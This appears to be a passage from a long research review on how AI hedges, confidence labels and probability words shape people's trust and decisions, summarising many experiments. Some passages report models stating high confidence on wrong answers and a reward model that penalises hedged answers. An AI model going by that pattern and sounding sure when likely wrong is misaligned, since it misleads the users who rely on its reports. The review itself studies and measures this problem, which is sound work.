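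Participants may also have been more reasonable than they appear from their scores. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation because it was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right on every question except the hardest. Someone used to models like these has good reason to prefer an AI's answer to "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested what people do when the AI is usually right.

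### Confidence labels and impressions

The largest recent experiment on confidence labels measured people's impressions of an AI, not their decisions. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question correctly or incorrectly. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or dosing a blood pressure drug.

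Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence rating, which appeared as a label, a chat bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw source icons, either alone or with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap between right and wrong answers was equally small (3.77 against 3.62). People could barely tell them apart, and the stated confidence affected their ratings about as much as correctness did. If high confidence had appeared only on right answers and low confidence only on wrong ones, the gap between right and wrong answers might have roughly doubled.

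Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by about 0.5 points when it was right and fell by 1.4 when it was wrong. The type of indicator then no longer significantly affected trust or people's overall impression of the chatbot. The researchers had asked about accuracy only before participants learned the result, so the experiment can't show whether the indicator's effect on perceived accuracy disappeared too.

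This result is weaker evidence against hedging than it may seem. Once a person knows whether an answer is right, a hedge on it adds no information. The comparison also combined the high and low versions of each indicator, so it doesn't show whether a low rating still mattered. When Warren and colleagues compared high ratings with low ones, people lost slightly more trust in an AI that had been confidently wrong.

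The researchers' survey of 1,000 AI users suggests that people value hedges but don't often ask for them. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when the AI was not confident. But asking the AI about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind searching online.

An earlier experiment, reported in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), measured both beliefs and decisions. People predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and confidence score, and then made a final prediction. They also estimated how likely the model was to be right. The groups differed in how confident their model was, what accuracy the researchers stated at the start, and what accuracy people later observed.

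Stated confidence clearly affected people's belief that the model was right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed the model. In the supplementary results, confidence explained about 11% of the variation in belief, but only 0.3% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model and 0.5% in how often they switched to its answer. The model's accuracy, especially the accuracy people had observed, generally had a larger effect on whether they followed the model, though the accuracy stated at the start also explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement and switching.

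The design also limits what readers can conclude about hedging. Each person worked with a model whose confidence was generally high or generally low, so the experiment compared these two groups of people. It didn't test whether someone follows a model less on the particular answers it hedges.

Hedges can improve people's impressions of an AI model even as their decisions get worse. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had people monitor AI models that classified images poorly. When a model gave low confidence to its errors on kinds of image it had not learned to classify, people thought more highly of how it worked, but they made decisions faster and performed worse.

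### Borrowed confidence

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to judge from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%.

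While working with the AI, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. When they worked alone again, it moved only partway back. Their accuracy didn't change. People who learned after each case whether they had been right moved less towards the AI's confidence.

This shift could lead people to misjudge when they need help. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own, so someone whose confidence rose to 80% would be overconfident by 16 percentage points. Earlier experiments found that people who are surer of themselves are more likely to reject advice. However, everyone in this experiment worked with the same AI, and no group worked without one, so practice might explain part of the change.

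If the AI did cause the shift, people clearly noticed its confidence. They seem to have treated that confidence partly as information about themselves, though it described only how likely the AI was to be right.

### Why other experiments find an effect

Hedges sometimes change what people do, so the strongest version of this view is false. In the medical experiment, people reported relying less on answers that began with "I'm not sure, but". In the car-buying experiment, red highlights doubled accuracy on the task where the AI tended to err. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer led people to follow fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

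One possible explanation is that hedges affect impressions but not decisions. The speed-dating experiment fits this pattern, but the medical and car-buying experiments found effects on behaviour, and Warren and colleagues found only small effects on impressions.

People can also change their beliefs without changing their decisions. Someone who starts out 60% sure of A, as in the earlier example, should switch to B whether a well-calibrated AI answers B with 70% or 90% confidence, though they should be much surer of B in the second case. A researcher who counted only how often people switched would wrongly conclude that they had ignored the AI's confidence. The difference in belief would matter if one mistake were much worse than the other, as with the icy roads, or if the person could check before deciding.

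Prominence doesn't explain the difference well either. In the medical experiment, about nine in ten people in the hedging groups noticed the AI's uncertainty. Warren and colleagues made their chat bubble more prominent than the plain label, but it had no greater effect on how accurate people thought the answer was.

Whether people can easily act on their doubts may matter more. In the car-buying task, one more query usually brought up the right figure. In Skitka's imaginary emergency, the contrary evidence was part of the question. But people in the flying task had to look away from a moving target to check a gauge, and people who saw Warren and colleagues' screenshots had no decision to make.

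Feedback can also make hedges seem less important, because people who have seen how often an AI is right can judge it by its record. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may give too much weight to a record of only a few cases. Even a long record shows only the AI's average accuracy. Someone who judged the AI in the worked example only by its record might follow every answer and miss the 7.5 points they could have gained from using the hedges. Most chatbot users get little feedback, so they need hedges more than people in experiments that reveal the right answers.

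People may also respond more to a hedge when they can compare it with unhedged answers from the same AI. In the medical and car-buying experiments, the same person saw some information with a warning and some without. Other studies offered less contrast. Skitka's "Verify" prompt appeared on every instruction, and each speed-dating model had a generally high or low level of confidence. Warren and colleagues showed each person only one answer, which they suggest may have weakened the effects they found. But contrast alone doesn't guarantee better decisions, since percentages that varied from question to question did not raise accuracy in the follow-up to the medical experiment.

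## Whether the hedge marks the wrong answers

All four views can be right, because the effect of a hedge depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 answers right and hedges 30 of the 100. The person asking would be right 65% of the time without help, and a more confident source would be right 60%. The table shows how often the person ends up right if they follow every answer, or if they replace the hedged ones.

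| Where the 30 hedges fall | Follow every answer | Use own judgement when the AI hedges | Use the confident rival when the AI hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong answers | 70% | 89.5% | 88% |
| Half on wrong answers, half on right ones | 70% | 74.5% | 73% |
| At random | 70% | 68.5% | 67% |
| All on right answers | 70% | 59.5% | 58% |

If every hedge falls on a wrong answer, a person who reacts to the hedges gains almost 20 points of accuracy. Turning to the confident rival also works well, and only overlooking the hedges works poorly. If the hedges fall at random, both ways of reacting lower accuracy, and a person who overlooks the hedges does best.

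Experiments on hedging also differ in whether the hedges mark the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random in the medical experiment, while the red highlights in the car-buying task fell mainly on a wrong figure. The car-buying experiment found a much larger benefit, as one would expect.

The table assumes that the person is as accurate on the hedged questions as on the others, which often isn't the case.

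### Confidence that is too high or too low throughout

An AI's confidence can mislead people by being too high or too low on average. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 people who judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% of the photographs right. The AI got 70% right in every group, but the confidence it displayed averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants practised on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's answer.

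In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same task with help in judging the AI. Before practising, they read whether its confidence was too low, about right or too high. They also learned after each practice photograph whether they had been right.

| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy, no help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
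| 70% (about right) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

A shift of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. In the first experiment, people who saw low confidence switched to the AI's answer on 17% of the photographs it got right, compared with 27% in the group with accurate confidence. People who saw high confidence switched to its answer on 41% of the photographs it got wrong, compared with 28%.

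Without help, only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. With help, the shares who recognised the miscalibration rose to 76% and 74%, but participants' decisions hardly improved.

Participants who knew the AI was overconfident lost trust in its answers, although in principle they could have discounted its confidence scores and kept using the answers. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 without help and 4.4 with it, even though the AI was equally accurate in both experiments. People who had help adopted fewer of its wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

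Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped people in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, but that AI was much more accurate than its users. Here, the AI was only about five points more accurate than its users.

Li and colleagues defined calibration by average confidence alone. Individual scores could vary by up to 15 points around that average, so an AI whose scores moved at random between 55% and 85% would have counted as well calibrated. The experiments therefore show that the general level of confidence matters, but they don't test whether people benefit when low scores mark the wrong answers.

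### Labels that give away the answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI conference on AI, 2026). They gave 184 people a set of 20 logic puzzles with five answer choices each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working without the AI got about 26% right.

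The researchers called a confidence label "calibrated" if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" ones. This is weaker evidence for calibrated confidence in the usual sense than it seems, because anyone who knew that a label was calibrated in the researchers' sense would know for certain whether the answer was right.

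Ordinary calibration doesn't reveal the answer like this, so the 20-point gain is better evidence of what perfect discrimination could achieve on these puzzles than of what a calibrated AI would achieve.

Every participant saw calibrated and miscalibrated labels mixed together from the same AI, so the experiment also didn't compare two AIs. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones, and five had the middle label. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label correctly indicated whether the AI's answer was right only slightly more often than chance, so participants had little reason to rely on it.

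Participants still relied on the AI's stated confidence. Among those whose first answer was wrong, most accepted a right answer that the AI gave with high confidence, and most rejected one that it gave with low confidence. People who react to labels this way will do better on puzzles where right answers are labelled high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. The result is good evidence that people act on hedges rather than overlook them. The size of the gap is less informative because it also depends partly on which puzzles had which label, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty may have affected the comparison.

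Participants' ratings of the AI's help depended more on how confident it was than on whether its confidence was calibrated. On a four-point scale, they rated its help at 2.48 when its confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. The difference between calibrated and miscalibrated labels was much smaller (2.21 against 2.09). This fits the view that people find an AI less appealing when it hedges, even when the hedge is warranted.

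People can use hedges that perfectly mark the wrong answers very well, once they have learned to trust them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI agent called Marvin. Players could rely on Marvin's answer, which earned a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later, which scored nothing. After each of the 50 questions in a game, players saw whether they had chosen well.

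In one version, Marvin sounded sure on every right answer and unsure on every wrong one. Players made the right choice 97% of the time. In a second version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded sure. Players made the right choice in 76% of these early rounds and 86% of the remaining 30, although Marvin hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones in those later rounds. In a third version, Marvin sounded unsure about five right answers early on. Players made the right choice 66% of the time at first but recovered to 98%.

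This suggests that confident mistakes do more lasting damage to a hedge's usefulness than needless caution does. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude those who weren't trying, which probably raised the scores. Players also got immediate feedback on every question, which chatbot users rarely get.

### Hedges from a model's own uncertainty

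Only an experimenter who knows the right answers can place hedges perfectly, because a model has to rely on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, published in September 2026, compared the two kinds of hedge directly.

The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which piece to place. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, can see 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one and report that it has done as asked.

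The researchers showed 210 people these recordings, stopping at one of the AI's replies. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions and said whether they would accept the placement or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to explain. Only about 36% of the placements were right. The last column of the table uses this share to estimate how often people would accept a right placement or decline a wrong one.

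| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% |

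With only the original message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. Describing the chosen piece helped a good deal, since people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Adding perfect hedges helped about as much again. People accepted 34% of the wrong placements that carried one of these hedges, down from 59% without the hedge, while their acceptance of right placements hardly changed. With these hedges, people decided about as well as those who could see the board.

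The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not significantly improve on the description alone. They lowered acceptance of the wrong placements they marked from 57% to 41%, which could be chance. Acceptance of the right placements they marked by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. That drop comes from only 13 placements, but its size suggests that people took the false warnings seriously.

About 69% of the model's hedges fell on wrong placements, but about 64% of all placements in the study were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. The experiment therefore compared perfect hedges with almost useless ones, and it does not show how much people would gain from hedges of middling quality. Participants also judged recordings, so they never saw how the AI would have replied if asked to explain.

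The study partly explains why the model's hedges were so poor. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when it spread the probability over many pieces. The spread increased when instructions became vaguer. But when the researchers filled the board with look-alike pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the spread hardly changed. The model often put most of the probability on one of the similar pieces, which could be the wrong one, instead of dividing it among them. A hedge based on the model's uncertainty can't warn people about mistakes like these.

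Newer models did little better on this task. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, discrimination ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, not far above chance (0.5). If a model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median, it would hedge 57% to 68% of its wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of its right ones.

### How well current models' hedges track their errors

Zhou and colleagues tested nine leading models of 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, on multiple-choice questions. Only about 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt unless the prompt encouraged it. Answers were wrong 47% of the time when the models sounded sure and 68% of the time when they sounded unsure, so the hedges gave some information about which answers were wrong.

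The researchers traced this reluctance to hedge to training on human preferences. They tested a reward model, which scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. The reluctance matters more because people take plain statements as confident. In a version of the trivia game without feedback, players relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty.

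Models hedge more often now, but most of their errors still come with no warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions and recorded their unprompted hedges. The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

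The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged answer. Discrimination was 0.56. When a question lacked a detail, the models asked about it roughly a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the question meant, and they hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions.

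The models hedged about 17% of their answers. Someone who would be right on half of those hedged questions would gain about 2.4 points by using their own judgement on them, but would still receive three quarters of the models' errors without a hedge. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged only about 18%. The researchers told the models to be concise and kept their reasoning to a minimum, which may have made hedges rarer than in ordinary use.

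Users can learn even less from the choice of hedging words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated several answers to each question and treated the model as confident in a statement if few of the repeated answers contradicted it. They then checked whether phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" consistently went with different levels of confidence.

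Within a task, the different hedging phrases went with very similar levels of consistency, and the level behind each phrase changed between tasks. The phrases ranked in a fairly stable order across tasks, but partly because the ranking included answers with no hedge. Without those answers, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can therefore learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but probably not much from whether the hedge is "perhaps" or "probably". The study measured how consistent the models were, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

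Some models do much better when a prompt asks for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) reported how well 15 models could state the probability that their own answers were right. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Picking at random from four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

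Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, scored 0.367.

The questions may have made it easier to score well. A quarter of them were unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model can easily detect that it is guessing on such a question, but errors on topics that seem familiar are harder to detect.

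Even very capable models can fail to show when they are likely to be wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. In one set of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5, but about 83% were right. In a harder version of the test, four of the five answers with scores between 60 and 89 were wrong. A low score was therefore a useful warning, but the model rarely gave one, and another 22 wrong answers had scores of 90 or more. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely.

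How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy also depends on the task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to judge an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. Hedges based on those models' confidence would have been useless or steered people away from the better answers.

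Asking models for their confidence after they work on a problem, rather than before, can help separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's discrimination in mathematics from 0.50 to 0.79. The improvement was modest for factual recall, which is closer to many everyday questions.

The discrimination of 0.56 for unprompted hedges lies between the two cases in the table at the start of this section, which are 0.5 when hedges fall at random and about 0.64 when half of them fall on wrong answers. If the AI in that example had discrimination of 0.56, falling back on one's own judgement would raise accuracy by about one point, and turning to the confident rival would lower it by half a point. How people respond to hedges this weak therefore makes little difference to their average accuracy. The 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics is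 well above both cases, so the best prompted confidence could be considerably more useful than the hedges models usually offer.

### What better discrimination is worth

An AI that gets slightly fewer answers right can be more helpful if it is better at showing which ones to doubt. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest version of their model, a person is right with the same probability $c$ on every question. They follow the AI when its confidence shows that it is more likely than they are to be right, and otherwise use their own answer. The AI's accuracy is $\theta$, and $d$ is the gap between its typical confidence on right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The person is then right with probability

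$$\theta\,[1 - \Phi(r)] + c\,[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$, and $r$ is the threshold at which the person starts to follow the AI, which depends on the other three quantities. The first part of the formula covers the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and the second covers the questions on which they use their own judgement.

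The results below are for a person who is right 65% of the time alone.

| AI's accuracy | Discrimination | Person's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.56 | 70.3% |
| 65% | 0.80 | 75.2% |
| 70% | 0.80 | 77.5% |

When the AI's discrimination is 0.56, the person does barely better than they would by always following it. They would gain more from an AI with discrimination of 0.80, even if it were no more accurate than they are. These figures assume the person knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, which real users rarely do.

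Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people who watched moving dots and judged which colour was most common. The AI's accuracy and discrimination varied between participants. People made better decisions when discrimination was higher, and in some cases a less accurate AI with better discrimination was more helpful. Under the formula, however, better discrimination doesn't help people whose own answers are nearly always wrong, because they should follow the AI every time and only its accuracy matters.

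### When people struggle on the same questions

Hedges that track errors can still fail to help if people have no better answer to use instead. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people who were shown an AI's confidence in each recommendation accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations and fewer of the low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. The AI's confidence tended to be low on cases that people also found hard, so those who rejected its advice often replaced it with a wrong answer of their own.

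Good hedges and a good fallback can partly make up for each other. If every hedged answer is wrong, people can't lose accuracy by rejecting them, however weak their own judgement is. On yes-or-no questions, they could even choose the opposite answer and always be right. The hedged answers that Sadi and colleagues recorded were right 36% of the time, so rejecting answers like those improves accuracy only if the fallback is right more often than that.

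A hedged answer with a 36% chance of being right is less reliable than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, but most people would do far worse than 36% on an open question about an obscure fact. Someone who has no idea which tribe Geronimo belonged to should therefore keep the hedged answer unless they can look it up.

People and the AI don't always find the same questions hard. In the medical and fact-checking experiments, people who could search the web did better than the AI on the questions it got wrong or was least sure about. Searching may help less when the AI has already searched the same web pages, because a person with a search engine is then more likely to make the same errors as the AI.

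## Whether people read the hedge as it was meant

A hedge on the right answer can still mislead readers if they take it to mean a different level of doubt than intended. Suppose a model gives its answer to a yes-or-no question a 55% chance of being right and calls it "possible". A reader who thinks "possible" means a 35% chance will conclude that the opposite answer is more likely. Although the model was honest and the reader paid attention to the hedge, the reader would have done better without it.

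### What "likely" means to different people

Organisations that regularly write about risk have tried to give such words fixed meanings. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares some of their scales. "Likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO.

Readers don't keep to these ranges. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, which tested people in Scotland, some users of avalanche forecasts took "likely" to mean less than 10% and others 100%. Forecasters disagreed too. Ten of 19 put "likely" at 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100, perhaps because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high.

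People take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). The paper also reports that people read the same word as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to be fairly consistent, so one reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, though some studies dispute this consistency. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found an average of 84% for "very likely" and 10% for "rare", with wide variation.

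People don't read opposite words as exact opposites either. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, used averages pooled from 20 older studies of people. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and those for "probable" and "improbable" to 84%, while exact opposites would add up to 100%. By these averages, an answer described as "unlikely to be right" sounds 15 percentage points less likely to be right than one described as "likely to be wrong".

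Petridis and colleagues also asked 19 language models what probability each of 11 such words stood for. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but generally gave them higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which people put at 37% and the models at about 51%, enough to change which answer to a yes-or-no question is more likely.

The number a model gives a hedging word in a test may not match how often the model is right when it uses that word. To check this, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, prompted two models to hedge and converted the hedges into numbers using a table of average human readings. These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

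There are two ways to close such a gap. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) picks the phrase whose average human interpretation matches the model's confidence. Duan and colleagues instead assign each phrase a probability based on how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. The second approach suits software that reads a model's answers, but it does little for people, who would have to learn what the phrases mean for each model.

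### What numbers gain and lose

A percentage means the same thing to everyone who understands percentages, and people can compare it with what is at stake. Words are too imprecise for that comparison, even when everyone agrees on a scale. In the US intelligence guidelines that *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested on readers, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. The road manager in the earlier example should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 17%, so a manager who knew the guidelines still couldn't tell from "ice is very unlikely" whether to salt.

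Most readers don't know by heart the scales that assign probabilities to words like "likely", and Wintle and colleagues note that readers often ignore them. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving people the climate panel's scale brought their interpretations only slightly closer to it. People also took words for high probabilities to mean lower ones than the panel intended, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones.

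The case against numbers is that they look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Few people can work out a precise probability for what they believe, and a vague word is an honest way to express a vague belief. A model that is overconfident in words may also be overconfident in percentages.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid workers to rate how confident 10,000 model-written sentences sounded, with five ratings for each sentence. Only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings fell within one standard deviation of the average given by the workers who had followed the instructions most reliably. This disagreement must come partly from carelessness, since a few workers gave the highest confidence rating to sentences that declined to answer. After discarding unreliable ratings, the researchers used the rest to test a small program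 that estimates how confident a sentence sounds to people.

The table shows how well GPT-5 mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on three sets of factual questions. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

| Questions | Words, no instruction | Words, told to hedge when unsure | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
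| PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

On the last two sets, the percentages were far more useful than the model's words for judging which answers to doubt. But they were also further from the model's real accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.32 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.25 for unprompted words. A reader comparing answers with one another would therefore prefer the percentages, though one who took each figure at face value might not.

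### What models know and what people think they know

The readings above are mostly of words shown on their own. In a real answer, the surrounding text can outweigh a hedge, for example when an explanation sounds authoritative. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's own confidence is conveyed to the reader in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

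The researchers measured each model's confidence using the probabilities it computes as it writes. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They then chose questions that ranged from low to high confidence.

In the main experiments, 301 people saw 40 questions each. They read the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, they saw the explanation the model wrote by default. In the second, they saw "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none.

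People who read the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' confidence separated the two fairly well. They also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

For all three models, "I am not sure" lowered readers' estimates most and "I am sure" least, as intended. Readers also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and 0.57 when people saw only the hedge and the answer. A long explanation after a hedge may therefore weaken the hedge's effect.

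Steyvers and colleagues next estimated what would happen if the model's wording matched its confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
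| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Matching closed about two thirds of the gap in discrimination for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o, which was somewhat underconfident on these questions, people's estimates were better calibrated than the model's own.

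Nobody in the experiment used a model that worked like this, though. The second experiment assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, and the researchers kept only the estimates where the two happened to match. They also picked the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still clearly better than with default explanations.

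The prompt also asked the model to explain why it was unsure, so it often supplied reasons for doubt. In one case, GPT-3.5 began by saying it was unsure about an answer that was correct and ended by recommending a wrong one. Some of the effect may come from such arguments rather than the words "I am not sure".

People's own answers didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an option, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They had learned which of the model's answers to doubt, but they didn't know better ones. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could search the web.

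### Marking the whole answer, a claim or a word

A long answer can contain one doubtful claim among ten sound ones, and readers can't tell which it is from a single hedge at the top. Marking the doubtful claim would identify it, but when Villavicencio and colleagues tested marks at three levels of detail on medical questions, none raised accuracy. Each level changed behaviour differently.

Shading the uncertain words in red raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% of questions to 73.0%. Participants could hover over a word to see its exact uncertainty and set how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded. Some said the shading guided their attention, and others called it "visual noise". Agreement may have risen because people took the unshaded words as confirmed, so an answer with little red seemed to have been checked.

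People who saw the diagram of separate claims searched the web for about 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong. People who saw no marks searched for about 34% overall, with no clear difference between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. So the diagram seems mainly to have saved people searches they didn't need.

The single percentage for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. The shaded words had no significant effect on confidence.

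The three displays differed in the source of their numbers as well as in placement. The model generated the percentages for whole answers and claims itself, while the shading came from the probability it had assigned to each word. These word probabilities are easy to misread, because a word can have a low probability either when the model might be wrong or when several other words would have worked equally well.

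*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this matters in programming. The researchers gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution written by OpenAI's Codex model. One version had no highlights. Another highlighted code the model had given a low probability. A third highlighted code that programmers were likely to change, based on what at least four of six other people had already changed. The second and third versions highlighted almost exactly the same amount of text.

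| Highlights | Average time (limit 10 minutes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Low-probability code | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Programmers finished significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits than when they marked low-probability code. The advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and none of the differences in tests passed were significant, so the benefit is less certain than it looks in the table.

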